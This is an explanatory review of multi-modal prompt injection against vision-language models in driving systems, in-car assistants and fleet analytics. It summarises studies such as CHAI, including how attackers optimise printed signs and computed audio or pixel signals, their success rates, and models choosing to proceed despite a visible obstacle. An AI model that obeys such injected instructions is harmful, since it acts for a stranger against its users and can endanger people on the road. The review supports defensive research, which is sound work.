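# Multi-modal injection attacks on vision-language AI in vehicles and fleet analytics: defences and open problems

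## What is multi-modal injection, and which vehicle systems does it concern?

Multi-modal injection is an attack on AI models that take in images or sound as well as text. The attacker places an instruction where the model's camera or microphone will pick it up, and the model follows it as if it came from the person or company in charge. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from driving, in which pedestrians are crossing in front of a car and a bystander holds up a sign with a short order to drive on. In the first attempts, the car's model correctly decided to stop. When the researchers changed the colours of one sign but kept its wording, the model decided to go.

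The researchers ran this test on images, so no pedestrian was at risk. *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, UC Santa Cruz's own account of the work, says the driving tests used real driving photographs and a small robotic car in the corridors of an engineering building, not a road car in traffic. Evidence in this field falls into three groups that need to be kept separate: attacks on an actual vehicle or product, attacks on a model alone, and harms that people infer from a system's design.

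### Direct and indirect injection

The model in the example is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and answers in text or actions. The developer supplies a text prompt that describes the task, and the camera supplies the images. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that the model should treat as data, so that the model follows them. This is a known problem in chatbots, where carefully worded input can make the model ignore safety rules, reveal sensitive information or take unintended actions.

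In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the model's input. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves the instructions somewhere the model will later read on another person's behalf, such as an email or a web page. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (2026), a study of how attackers could reach in-car assistants, calls the outcome a "confused deputy," meaning that the assistant mistakes the attacker's intention for the user's and acts on it with the user's authority.

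Multi-modal injection is prompt injection carried by an image, a sound or another sensor signal instead of typed text. On the road it is usually indirect. Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who stands outside the vehicle and cannot touch it or tamper with the camera feed. The attacker is also "black-box", able to observe the model's outputs but not its internal parameters. They are more generous to the attacker in assuming that he or she can test signs on the same model beforehand and knows the developer's prompt, which they say often leaks or appears in product documentation. These last two assumptions may hold for a research system built on a public model, but this is less obvious for a carmaker's private model.

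### Attacks that look similar

In an injection, a third party supplies the instruction and the person relying on the model is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. Jailbreaks can also use images. FigStep, an earlier attack that Burbano and colleagues review, turns a forbidden request into a picture of text so that the model's safety training fails to catch it. This is a jailbreak because the person who submits the picture wants the answer. Researchers do not always keep to this distinction, and Burbano and colleagues at one point call their own attack a "cross-modal jailbreak".

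Misclassification is a different failure, in which a model reports something false about what it sees. Stickers on a stop sign might cause a detector to miss the sign. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, notes that this often does limited damage because a car that misses a stop sign can still sense cross traffic and brake. An injected command targets the decision itself. Ismail also says that the sign attack gets past such redundant safety measures, but the photographs can't support that claim, because a model answering questions about a photograph has no radar or automatic brake as a backup.

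A typographic attack places readable words in a scene or image to change a model's output. The words may only cause misclassification, as when a false label on a parked van leads a model to describe it as an ambulance. The attack counts as injection when the model follows the words as an instruction, for example by pulling over in response to a sign that reads "pull over".

Sensor spoofing feeds a sensor false signals so that it detects nonexistent objects or misses real ones. For instance, attackers can add false points to the three-dimensional picture that a car builds with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Researchers often say that such attacks "inject" points, but the points contain no instruction. A bystander's sign, by contrast, is a real object that the camera records accurately. Radar and lidar can detect that the road ahead is blocked, which conflicts with the sign's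 instruction, but they cannot show that the sign is fake.

A backdoor requires access at a much earlier stage, when an attacker can tamper with the model's training data or parameters so that it misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears, such as a meaningless symbol, and behaves normally otherwise. Injection needs no such access because it relies on the model's ordinary ability to read or listen. The two could look identical to a bystander, since in both cases a car passes a sign and does something strange. But defending against a backdoor requires checks on the training process, which would do little to prevent injection.

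### Why a conventional sign detector cannot take orders

A conventional traffic-sign detector takes an image and returns the location of each sign and a category from a fixed list. An attacker can make it misclassify a sign or miss one, which can be dangerous. But the attacker cannot make it return a category outside the list or a command its designers didn't plan for, and cannot use words in its input to change its task.

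A VLM is built differently. Burbano and colleagues write it as

y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) )

where I is the image, p is the developer's text prompt and y is the answer. The vision encoder f_v and the text component f_t convert their inputs into lists of numbers in one shared space. The language model f_l then combines them and writes the answer. Words on a sign therefore end up in the same component as the developer's instructions. Burbano and colleagues give the example of a police drone that abandons its search because a sign tells it to, and point out that this could not happen with simpler perception networks.

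An attacker can still cause only the actions that the rest of the system accepts from the model. In the researchers' formal description, the answer y comes from a set of labels, and the attacker picks a target from that set. If a vehicle accepts only "stop", "go" and a few turns from its model, an injected sentence, however elaborate, can only trigger one of those commands. The same sentence could do more in a system that lets its model send messages or change settings.

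### Models that advise or plan driving

*A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, 2025) separates models that interpret and explain a road scene from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which also produce the driving action. An outsider's main way to attack either kind is through the road-facing camera. Anyone who can put text in front of the car can reach it, including a pedestrian, a billboard owner or the driver of the truck ahead. Harm could follow within seconds if nothing else checks the model's decision, and the extent of those other checks depends on the manufacturer.

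Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, keeps its VLM out of real-time control because VLMs are too slow and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A faster part of the system combines camera, lidar and radar data for immediate reactions. The VLM, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, contributes high-level "hints", for example about what a police officer's hand signals mean at a collision.

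Those hints reach the planning stage. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the fast component and the VLM both feed a decoder that generates the vehicle's possible paths. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire, and the VLM can prompt the car to take another route or turn around even if the lanes around the fire are clear. The full-size models are too big to run on board, so Waymo uses them to train smaller ones with the same two-part structure (distillation). NVIDIA offers other developers a similar arrangement with its Alpamayo models, in which large-scale reasoning stays in the cloud and smaller distilled models run in production vehicles.

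Waymo also has a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This should stop a car from following a sign's instruction to drive at pedestrians. The layer would be less likely to reject a legal but pointless detour caused by a false hint. That is an inference from the published design, and neither of Waymo's posts reports a test of it.

Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, instead puts language inside the driving model. Its *2025 Interim Report* (2025) describes the VLA Driver as one model that combines "spatial, language, and behavioral intelligence", reasons about the scene and generates the car's behaviour. A later company filing lists the model as standard on two electric SUVs, the i8 and the i6, which reached their first customers in August and September 2025. A second version began rolling out to cars already on the road on September 10,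 2026, covering nearly one million users, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026). Li Auto sells the system as assisted driving, so the person at the wheel is still responsible for supervising it.

In February 2026, an unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail that no production car yet had a VLM solely governing its behaviour. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, said that sign attacks would be a concern only for a system that relied solely on a VLA for sensing and control, and that its own products combine several models with "mathematically provable safety guardrails". Both responses address the case where such a model is solely in control. Language models do play a part in how some production cars drive, but Li Auto's description does not rule out other checks between the model and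 the brakes, so the unnamed source may well be right.

A product's name does not reliably show whether the system uses language internally. XPENG, another Chinese maker, also calls its supervised driving system VLA 2.0, but says it removed the language-based layers and now converts perception directly into driving decisions. Removing those layers eliminates the intermediate text that Burbano and colleagues aimed to corrupt. The network may still respond to written words, since any driving network has to respond to some signs.

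The same caution applies to "end-to-end" systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands and may or may not contain a language model. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies pursuing this approach, which Waymo says cannot meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11*, a third-party copy of Tesla's release notes, lists expanding "reasoning" to all behaviours beyond destination handling as an upcoming improvement. This implies that the car already uses some kind of reasoning when it arrives, but it is unclear from the wording whether a language model does it.

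### Cabin assistants

A cabin assistant is a vehicle's conversational system, which answers occupants and can operate some functions. It takes in speech through microphones, and often also messages, calendar entries and replies from online services. The microphones can also pick up passengers, the radio and a video playing on a phone, and anyone with the driver's number can send a message that the assistant may read. An instruction hidden in a text message is ordinary indirect injection. The injection becomes multi-modal when sound carries the instruction. This matters most for audio-language models, which process sound and text together without first transcribing the sound.

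These assistants are now common. GM (2026) announced in April that about 4 million vehicles in the United States, from model year 2022 onward, were eligible for an upgrade to Google's Gemini. Walford (2026), in *GM to Build It’s Own AI in-Dash Assistant*, reported in August that the rollout had begun. Gemini in these cars can summarise and read out messages, write and send replies, choose media and set routes. It has no role in driving, and it does not change the cabin temperature, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Some GM Cars Already on the Road to Get AI Assistant*. Tesla added hands-free activation of the Grok assistant in its spring 2026 update, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches Spring Update 2026 software with ‘Hey Grok’ and more*.

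GM's next assistant will have more control over the car. In *GM Is Turning OnStar Into An AI Assistant For Your Car*, Perez reported in October 2026 that the company's own OnStar assistant would arrive on the 2027 Cadillac Lyriq in the coming months and would adjust the climate control, switch on the dome lights, and open the glove box and charge port. Other makers' assistants already do similar things. *Agent2Agent Threats*, which names products from BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz, lists climate, windows, lighting, navigation and reservations among the functions that production assistants can operate.

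None of these functions steers the car, and the most immediate danger is probably distraction. *Agent2Agent Threats* cites research in which drivers' attention took up to 27 seconds to recover after a voice interaction ended. An assistant that announced a false engine failure on a motorway, or kept asking the driver questions, could cause harm without operating any of the car's controls. The paper also describes slower harms, such as an assistant that asks the driver's family for money, or one that stores an instruction in its memory and later reveals the car's location. It presents these as threat-model scenarios, not as attacks on a particular car.

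The timing of an attack also depends on when the assistant reads the hostile material. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* distinguishes the "poison path", by which the material reaches the assistant, from the "trigger path", the events that cause the assistant to read it. A hostile message could sit unread for days and take effect when the driver asks to hear their texts.

The systems that handle speech and driving are also not fully separate in every vehicle. Gasgoo's *Li Auto OTA 8.2 Update Released, Enhanced VLA Driver Model Launches* describes an update that extended Li Auto's driving model to charging stops. A driver can begin one by naming one of the company's charging stations aloud, so something said in the cabin can influence where the driving system takes the car. The link is narrow, and the driver still supervises the car.

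### Fleet analytics

Fleet analytics software searches, summarises or scores video and telemetry (data such as speed and braking) from many vehicles. It takes in the widest range of input of the three kinds of system, because every camera in the fleet records whatever it passes. Anyone on the road, or a driver whose performance the software scores, could put words in front of one of those cameras.

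The effect of an injected instruction depends on what the software produces. Work Truck's *Netradyne Unveils Video LiveSearch Powered by Natural Language and Edge AI* describes a current product that lets managers search road-facing footage in ordinary language and returns the best-matching clips. An injected instruction could steer a tool that only ranks clips towards the wrong ones, but an attacker could do more with a tool that writes incident summaries or driver scores, because people act on what it writes.

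Harm would normally result from those people's decisions, hours or weeks after the camera recorded the scene, such as an unfair coaching session or a badly decided insurance claim. Someone could review the video in the meantime, but might not if the software had already reported that it showed nothing important.

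## Why would a model obey words that it sees or hears?

Driving models, cabin assistants and fleet analytics tools can each pass their developer's instructions and their sensor data to a single language model, which cannot reliably identify who wrote the words it processes.

### From camera frame to answer

The vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, divides the pixels of a camera frame into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes what the patch shows. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) describes the classic design, in which a second, smaller network then converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. A tokenizer cuts the text prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model looks up a vector for each one.

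The language model takes in both sets of vectors and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. Burbano and colleagues write this as y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) ), where f_v processes the image I, f_t processes the prompt p, and f_l generates the answer y.

Models differ in how they take in the image. According to *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL places image vectors directly among the text vectors, LLaVA and InternVL3 use a learned converter, and Llama-3.2-Vision has dedicated layers that give the language model access to the image. In every case, the image helps determine the answer. The formula has a place for images and text but none for authority, so an official speed limit and a bystander's placard are both part of I.

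### A worked example

Suppose a developer builds a driving assistant on a model of this kind. The system prompt, which is the developer's standing instruction, tells it to follow the planned route, obey traffic signs and answer with "drive on", "stop", "turn left" or "turn right". The route goes straight ahead. The camera frame shows a junction with a temporary sign that reads "turn right", and a fixed question then asks what the car should do. The model receives a single sequence:

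s₁ … s₆₀, v₁ … v₅₀₀, q₁ … q₁₂

The s vectors come from the system prompt, the v vectors from the frame and the q vectors from the question. The lengths are illustrative. A few of the v vectors cover the sign. Many formats also insert marker tokens to show where the system prompt and the image begin and end.

The model combines these vectors through attention, in which each position takes a weighted sum of the vectors at earlier positions. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write the sum for a position c that influences a decision roughly as follows:

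h_c = Σ_(j in T) α_cj W h_j + Σ_(j in U) α_cj W h_j

T is the set of trusted positions and U the set of untrusted ones. The weight α_cj sets how much position j counts, and W is a matrix learned in training. In the example, T contains the developer's words and U contains the frame. The researchers split the sum in two, but the model applies the same W to every position and adds up all the results, so the sign can outweigh the system prompt if the weights on the sign's positions are large enough. Because the question comes after the image, the vectors at the question's positions already contain information from the frame before the model writes its first word.

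Pant and colleagues go further and argue that no defence working purely inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection. Part of their proof concerns how well anyone could guess, from a vector alone, whether it came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions never overlap. A perfect guess therefore requires no overlap at all. For typed text it is easy to show that they overlap, because the word "stop" has the same starting vector whoever typed it. For vectors deeper in the model, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap instead of proving one. Their argument is about text, and it rules out a guarantee, which still leaves room for defences that work most of the time.

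The security property they define does apply to driving. It requires a model's control decisions to depend on what an untrusted input means, not on how it is encoded. In the test by Burbano and colleagues, changing a sign's colours but not its wording changed the decision, which looks like a visual version of the same failure.

### What markers can and can't tell the model

The starting vectors of image patches and typed words are easy to tell apart. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, gave 11 open models an image and a caption that described something else, then asked what was in one of the two. All but one model used the correct source more often than the wrong one, and the best two almost always did.

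Models that wrap the image in start and end markers generally did better. When the researchers removed or swapped the markers in three of the strongest models, performance fell but did not reverse, because image vectors are recognisable even without the markers. A simple classifier separated image vectors from caption vectors perfectly before the language model processed them.

A driving model could therefore identify the camera as the source of "turn right". The source alone doesn't determine whether the model should obey, because the developer told it to obey traffic signs, which also come through the camera.

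Developers also use markers to rank sources, for example to separate a user's request from a web page that the model has fetched. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models maintain this ranking internally. They trained classifiers to recognise the internal trace of each marker, then wrapped text that sounded like a user in the marker for fetched material. In four models, the classifiers still gave the text a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% for injected commands that looked least like a user's internally to 70% for those that looked most like one.

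Those experiments involved only text. If VLMs treat words in images the same way, a sign phrased like a developer's command would influence them more than an advertisement would. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

### Why a roadworks sign and a hostile sign look alike

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "trust boundary confusion" for a model's difficulty in deciding whether the user or the environment should take priority. The paper illustrates this with three road scenes that all contain the words "turn right". One sign directs the car around a roadblock, another is parking signage unrelated to the trip, and an attacker has placed the third to send the car off a cliff. The researchers class a sign as helpful or misleading by what would happen if the system followed it, but the model has to decide whether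 to follow the sign before it can observe the outcome.

A model can act on irrelevant text or fail to act on a road sign. In edited photographs of real streets, the researchers' unprotected model turned right because of a billboard, and in another scene it drove on despite a "road closed" sign. These are single examples from a model tested on its own, so they don't show how often either error occurs.

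A genuine roadworks sign usually comes with other evidence, such as cones, barriers and a standard typeface. A model can use these clues to judge whether a sign is plausible, but an attacker can copy many of them. A record of planned road closures would be harder to fake from the roadside, and it would have to reach the vehicle through a channel other than the camera.

Driving may make the attacker's job easier in one respect, because a driving model gets much the same question all the time, namely what the vehicle should do next. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI glasses, notes that the scene narrows down the likely questions even though wearers can ask anything. People near an exit sign, for example, tend to ask for directions. An attacker can therefore prepare text for the scene without knowing the exact question.

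### Reading the words and acting on them

Multi-modal injection can work in two ways. The model can read legible words and act on them, or a computed signal can push it towards an output without any legible words.

In a first test, Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, showed models a photograph of a tiger with a legible sentence printed on it, telling them to give a greeting instead of a description. All the models could report what the text said when asked. Those with 3 to 32 billion parameters did not follow it, while Llava-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and the GPT-4 models did. Only the GPT-4 models obeyed a harder instruction to act as if the tiger were a cat. The test used one photograph, and the models differed in more than size, but the results suggest that reading an instruction and following it are separate abilities.

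The main experiment used 500 photographs of cats and dogs. Zhu asked Llava-Next-72B to choose each animal's breed from four options, and it was right 91.0% of the time. Zhu then added to each picture a faint written instruction to name a particular wrong breed. The best version of the attack made the model choose that breed in 37.6% of pictures when each pixel could change by at most about 3% of the brightness range, and in 76.6% when the limit was about 13%. Without the attack, the model would have chosen that breed in about 3% of pictures if its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

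Zhu also tried computed pixel changes under the same caps, and these produced the chosen breed in at most 7.8% and 12.6% of pictures. The comparison favours text because Zhu calculated the changes on a smaller related model, or on the vision encoder that the two models share, and then transferred them to the 72-billion-parameter model. Calculating them on the larger model itself would have taken too much computing power. The experiment shows that text can attack a large model with little computing power, but not that text is the stronger attack when the attacker has full access.

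A model that reads better can be easier to inject, because a model can't follow an instruction that it can't read. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) measured this by rendering 1,000 harmful requests as images at twelve text sizes. The attack success rate rose sharply once the text was large enough to read and then levelled off.

| Model | Smallest text (% success) | Best image result (%) | Same request typed (%) |
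|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 7.7 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | 21.6 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 15.0 | 75.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9 | 48.2 | 48.9 |

Above the threshold, models differ mostly in whether they comply. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) likewise attributes success to whether the model can parse the text and whether its safety training makes it refuse. Both studies concern jailbreaks, though, and in the one with the table, the prompt told the model to follow the instructions in the image. The results are therefore good evidence about legibility but weaker evidence about how a model treats a stranger's sign that nobody asked it to follow.

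Models don't always follow text they can read. Chang and colleagues found that most of the seven models they tested could detect text overlaid on an image more than 80% of the time. In one comparison, though, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions and only 3.7% of the helpful ones, while GPT-4o followed 8.0% and 65.0%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the exact figures may no longer apply. The trade-off between resisting misleading text and following helpful text matters more for driving, where a model that ignored all written words would be safe from hostile signs but miss "road closed".

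### Signals without legible words

An attacker who has a model's parameters can calculate which small pixel changes would make a chosen answer more likely, apply them and repeat. The result is an adversarial perturbation. The model's probability of writing an answer with tokens t₁ to t_L is

P(t₁ … t_L | I, p) = Π P(t_i | t₁ … t_(i−1), I, p)

and the attacker adjusts I to raise that product. *Localize and Neutralize* distinguishes images that work only with one particular prompt from "universal" images that also work to some degree with prompts the attacker hasn't seen. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) uses changes to the image alone to replace the user's task with the attacker's. This is why a computed signal can count as injection even though nobody could read an instruction in it.

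Chang and colleagues tested both legible instructions and pixel changes on image-editing agents. On an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, legible instructions worked less than 6% of the time, but pixel changes calculated for that model produced the attacker's plan in 94% of cases. On GPT-4o, whose parameters they did not have, the transferred pixel changes worked in at most 1.3% of cases, while the most effective legible wording worked 29% of the time on average.

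A model's resistance to one route is therefore poor evidence of its resistance to the other. A defence against one can also fail against the other. A filter that looks for written words would miss a computed signal, and smoothing out faint pixel patterns would leave an ordinary sign readable. The computed attack also required control over every pixel of a digital image, which a bystander with a sign doesn't have.

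### Tests of causes inside the model

Several studies from 2026 changed a model's internal state to see what its reading depends on. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, compared photographs containing text with copies in which the text was painted out. They identified the main directions in which each model's vectors differed between the two versions, then removed those directions while the model was running. At the most sensitive layer, this lowered text-reading accuracy by 44 to 75 percentage points, depending on the model. Reading barely changed when they instead removed directions derived from painting out random areas without text.

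Removing the reading signal had different side effects in different models. In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing it at about the midpoint of the network raised the score on a counting test from 91.4% to 95.7%. In InternVL3.5-4B, the signal appears in the first few layers, and removing it there cut a spatial reasoning score from 69.2% to 25.0%. Steinberg and Gal propose their method as a way to study injection, but they measured reading and did not test whether the model stopped obeying hostile text. All five models they tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

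Other work also finds that models use some of the same components for reading and seeing. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) identifies the parts of CLIP, a widely used vision encoder trained to match images with captions, that carry written words. It reduces their influence while the model runs, but still has to trade robustness against perception. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) reports that, in four VLMs, components responsible for reading text can also put into words what non-text parts of an image mean. A carmaker that switched off a model's ability to read might therefore damage its perception of the road, and the model would no longer be able to read real signs.

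It is less clear how words a model reads come to function as a command. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, found that VLMs form a similar internal summary of a task whether the task is given as text or images, and that a summary taken from one format can trigger the task in the other. This could help explain why an instruction in an image can act like a typed one.

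Two later studies disagree about where a model resolves conflicts between sources. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) blocked connections inside models and concluded that the choice between image and text is made at the positions of the user's instruction. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) gave models pictures that contradicted common knowledge, such as a blue banana, and swapped internal states between runs. Swapping states at text positions changed at most 2% of answers, whereas swapping them at image positions reproduced most of the effect. The tasks differed, which may explain the disagreement, and neither study traced how a hostile sign affects a driving decision.

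### Sound

In older voice assistants, a speech recogniser turns sound into text, a language model processes the text, and a third component speaks the reply. Chen, Wang and colleagues explain in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that this process loses acoustic detail and adds delay, so newer audio-language models take in the sound directly. The paper describes three designs for these newer models.

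Discrete-token models replace the features of each short stretch of sound with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook:

z_t = argmin_k ‖e_t − c_k‖

where e_t is the set of features at time t and c_k is entry k in the codebook. The codebook works as a vocabulary of sounds, and the language model has a vector for each entry just as it does for each word. Continuous-feature models skip the codebook and convert the features directly into the language model's space, much as a VLM converts image patches. Hybrid models combine both kinds of vector. In all three, sound joins the text before the language model produces its answer.

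A model's design can affect how easily it can be attacked. Chen and colleagues attacked 13 models with computed sounds. The attackers' text appeared in 23 to 57% of responses from SpeechGPT, a discrete-token model with a codebook of only 1,000 entries, against an average of more than 91% for the other models. The researchers attribute this to the small codebook, which limits how finely an attacker can adjust the signal. Two other discrete-token models, with codebooks of more than 16,300 entries, gave no such protection.

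A driving VLM receives the developer's instructions as text and the street as an image. Sound removes that distinction too, because the driver's request and a voice on the radio come through the same cabin microphones. Either could be a command or something to be analysed, so marking the input as audio does not tell the model which it is.

Both routes also exist for audio. An attacker can mix a spoken instruction into other audio, but people may hear it, and it works only on models that follow spoken instructions. A computed sound can instead make the model write the attacker's instruction in its own response, and the model may then act on it as if the user had asked. Chen and colleagues also trained their sounds to draw more of the model's attention.

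Transcribing speech first means that only the recogniser's text reaches the language model, which limits attacks but doesn't prevent them. Researchers have long been able to make speech recognisers mishear by altering the audio, and a clearly spoken command from the radio would appear in the transcript. Unless the system also records who was speaking, the transcript would omit the one clue in the sound itself, that the voice was not the driver's.

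## Can a printed sign redirect a vehicle?

Researchers have used printed signs to change the commands that vision-language models give to small robotic vehicles, in some tests more than 90% of the time. No equivalent test on a production car was known as of December 2026. Whether the robot results apply to cars on the road depends largely on how much the attacker had to know and what the researchers counted as success.

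### How CHAI designs a sign

A sign with an order on it often fails to redirect a vehicle, as in the first attempts at the pedestrian crossing. Burbano and colleagues developed CHAI to find signs that work more reliably. They assume a black-box attacker who can test signs on the model and knows the developer's prompt, but doesn't know exactly which image the camera will capture, so one sign has to work from several viewpoints.

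CHAI first uses a language model to draw up a shortlist of brief commands, guided by feedback on which ones have already changed the target model's answer. It then searches for the combination of command and colours that works on the most pictures. The method could also vary a sign's size, font and position, but the researchers kept the search small to limit the number of queries. A longer search might produce more effective signs.

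They define the attack success rate over n pictures as

ASR = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(p, g(I_i, π)) = y_i ]

where g adds a sign with design π to picture I_i, f gives the model's answer under the developer's prompt p, and y_i is the answer the attacker wants. Each match counts as 1 and everything else as 0. The result is a share of answers, so an attack can count as successful even if no vehicle moves.

### Results on road photographs

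The driving test uses DriveLM, a research system that prompts a VLM with a series of questions about six camera views, then with a question about what the car should do. Burbano and colleagues used it to test two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B. The second is an open model small enough to run on a local computer. The photographs came from nuScenes, a public collection that a prototype car recorded in city traffic. They picked scenes in which a wrong command could cause a collision and added the signs digitally.

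On the photographs used to design the signs, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 81.8% of the time and InternVL 54.7%. The researchers also tried the same signs on photographs they hadn't used in the design, and ran two drone tasks on simulated pictures. In one, a drone has to choose a safe rooftop for an emergency landing. In the other, a tracking system called CloudTrack has to find a particular police car.

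| Task, new pictures | GPT-4o, no sign (%) | GPT-4o, sign (%) | InternVL, no sign (%) | InternVL, sign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Drone landing | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Drone tracking | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |

GPT-4o's results barely changed on the new pictures, which suggests the signs did not depend on details of the original scenes. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o is easier to attack because it reads text better.

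InternVL's driving result is harder to interpret. The model gave the attacker's answer in a third of trials with no sign, and the sign added only 18 percentage points, with a reported spread of about 15 points on each figure. InternVL seems to be unreliable at this task even without a sign, rather than resistant to signs.

The driving figures also combine attacks meant to make the car proceed, stop or turn. When Burbano and colleagues counted only attempts to make the car proceed, the rates on the original photographs were similar to the combined figures, at 84.2% for GPT-4o and 55.2% for InternVL.

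The tracking task is weaker evidence that models follow printed instructions. In the researchers' example, putting a police department's name on a civilian car made the system mistake it for the patrol car it was looking for. This typographic attack caused a misclassification; the model did not follow an order. The attacker did benefit from knowing the drone's prompt, which described the patrol car.

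### The earlier baseline

Burbano and colleagues compared CHAI with SceneTAP, an earlier typographic attack by Cao and colleagues. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, explains that SceneTAP uses a language model to plan text that suits the scene and place it where it is likely to mislead a VLM while looking natural to people. SceneTAP also worked with text placed in physical environments.

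In the landing task, SceneTAP succeeded against GPT-4o in 6.3% of trials and CHAI in 72.8%. The gap was smaller in the tracking task, where SceneTAP succeeded in 77.0% of trials and CHAI in 92.0%. CHAI also did better in driving and in every test on InternVL. The comparison somewhat favours CHAI, because SceneTAP was designed to cause wrong answers about images, and Burbano and colleagues had to adapt it to target control commands.

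SceneTAP designs its text for one known picture, and Burbano and colleagues tested how well signs designed that way work on new pictures. When they designed a separate CHAI sign for each landing picture, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o 84.4% of the time on that picture but 48.4% of the time on new ones. A sign designed for several pictures at once reached 71.4% on new ones. An attacker on a real street can't predict the exact camera frame, so the figures for new pictures are the relevant ones.

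A version of CHAI that used InternVL's parameters performed about as well as the black-box version. In the landing task with another open model, LLaVA-1.6, a computed patch with no legible words succeeded in 10% of trials when it covered 5.5% of the picture and in 40% when it covered 64%.

### The small robotic car

For the physical test, the researchers placed a second robot directly in front of a small camera-equipped car as an obstacle, so the correct command was to stop. They printed the signs on paper and put them on the obstacle or beside the car's path. They also varied the lighting and the obstacle's position.

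| Model | No sign (%) | Sign on the obstacle (%) | Sign alongside (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 87.8 | 92.5 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4 | 54.3 | 42.1 |

The percentages come from the models' answers to photographs taken with the car's camera, so they are not collision rates, although UC Santa Cruz describes the signs as overriding the car's navigation. They show that the signs can still affect the models' answers despite printing, poor light and lens distortion, which the tests with digitally added signs could not establish.

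In the trials without an attack, the researchers removed the sign instead of replacing it with one that carried neutral words, so some of the effect could come from having any sheet of text in view. The wording probably accounts for most of it, though, because GPT-4o cited the sign when it explained its decision.

In that explanation, GPT-4o identified the robot in its way and noted that moving forward could lead to a collision, but still chose to proceed on the grounds that the sign suggested it was safe. Given a road photograph with pedestrians crossing, the model identified the pedestrians but still chose to turn left, describing the turn as following the traffic signals. In a third example, it followed the attacker's sign over a genuine stop sign in the same picture.

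In these examples, the model had the information it needed but gave the sign too much weight. Better object detection would not fix that. Asking the model to reason before acting did not prevent it either, although a separate checker might detect cases where the model's explanation predicts a crash but its command is to proceed. The checker could not fully rely on the explanation, since the reasons a model writes down are not always the ones that determined its answer.

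### Wording matters more than appearance, with an exception

Burbano and colleagues tested the effects of wording and colour separately by removing one part of the design at a time. One version kept the colour search but used weaker wording. The other used the shortlisted commands in plain colours such as black and white.

| Task and model | Weaker wording, chosen colours (%) | Shortlisted wording, plain colours (%) | Full design (%) |
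|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, GPT-4o | 58.3 | 66.2 | 84.2 |
| Driving, InternVL | 43.1 | 50.6 | 55.2 |
| Landing, GPT-4o | 6.3 | 25.5 | 72.8 |
| Landing, InternVL | 26.0 | 58.8 | 66.4 |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 86.5 | 92.0 |
| Tracking, InternVL | 40.5 | 84.9 | 92.5 |

The researchers conclude that wording matters more than appearance, and the tracking results strongly support this. The landing results for GPT-4o are the exception, because choosing the colours nearly tripled the success rate of the shortlisted wording. According to UC Santa Cruz, the researchers don't yet know why appearance can matter so much.

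The two driving rows probably understate the importance of wording. For the landing and tracking tasks, the weaker wording came from SceneTAP. For driving, the researchers picked a random entry from CHAI's own shortlist, so CHAI had generated even the weaker commands for the purpose.

The plain-colour column may matter most to defenders. An ordinary-looking sign changed GPT-4o's driving decision in about two-thirds of trials, so a filter for strange colours would miss many attacks.

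### An attacker who doesn't know the question

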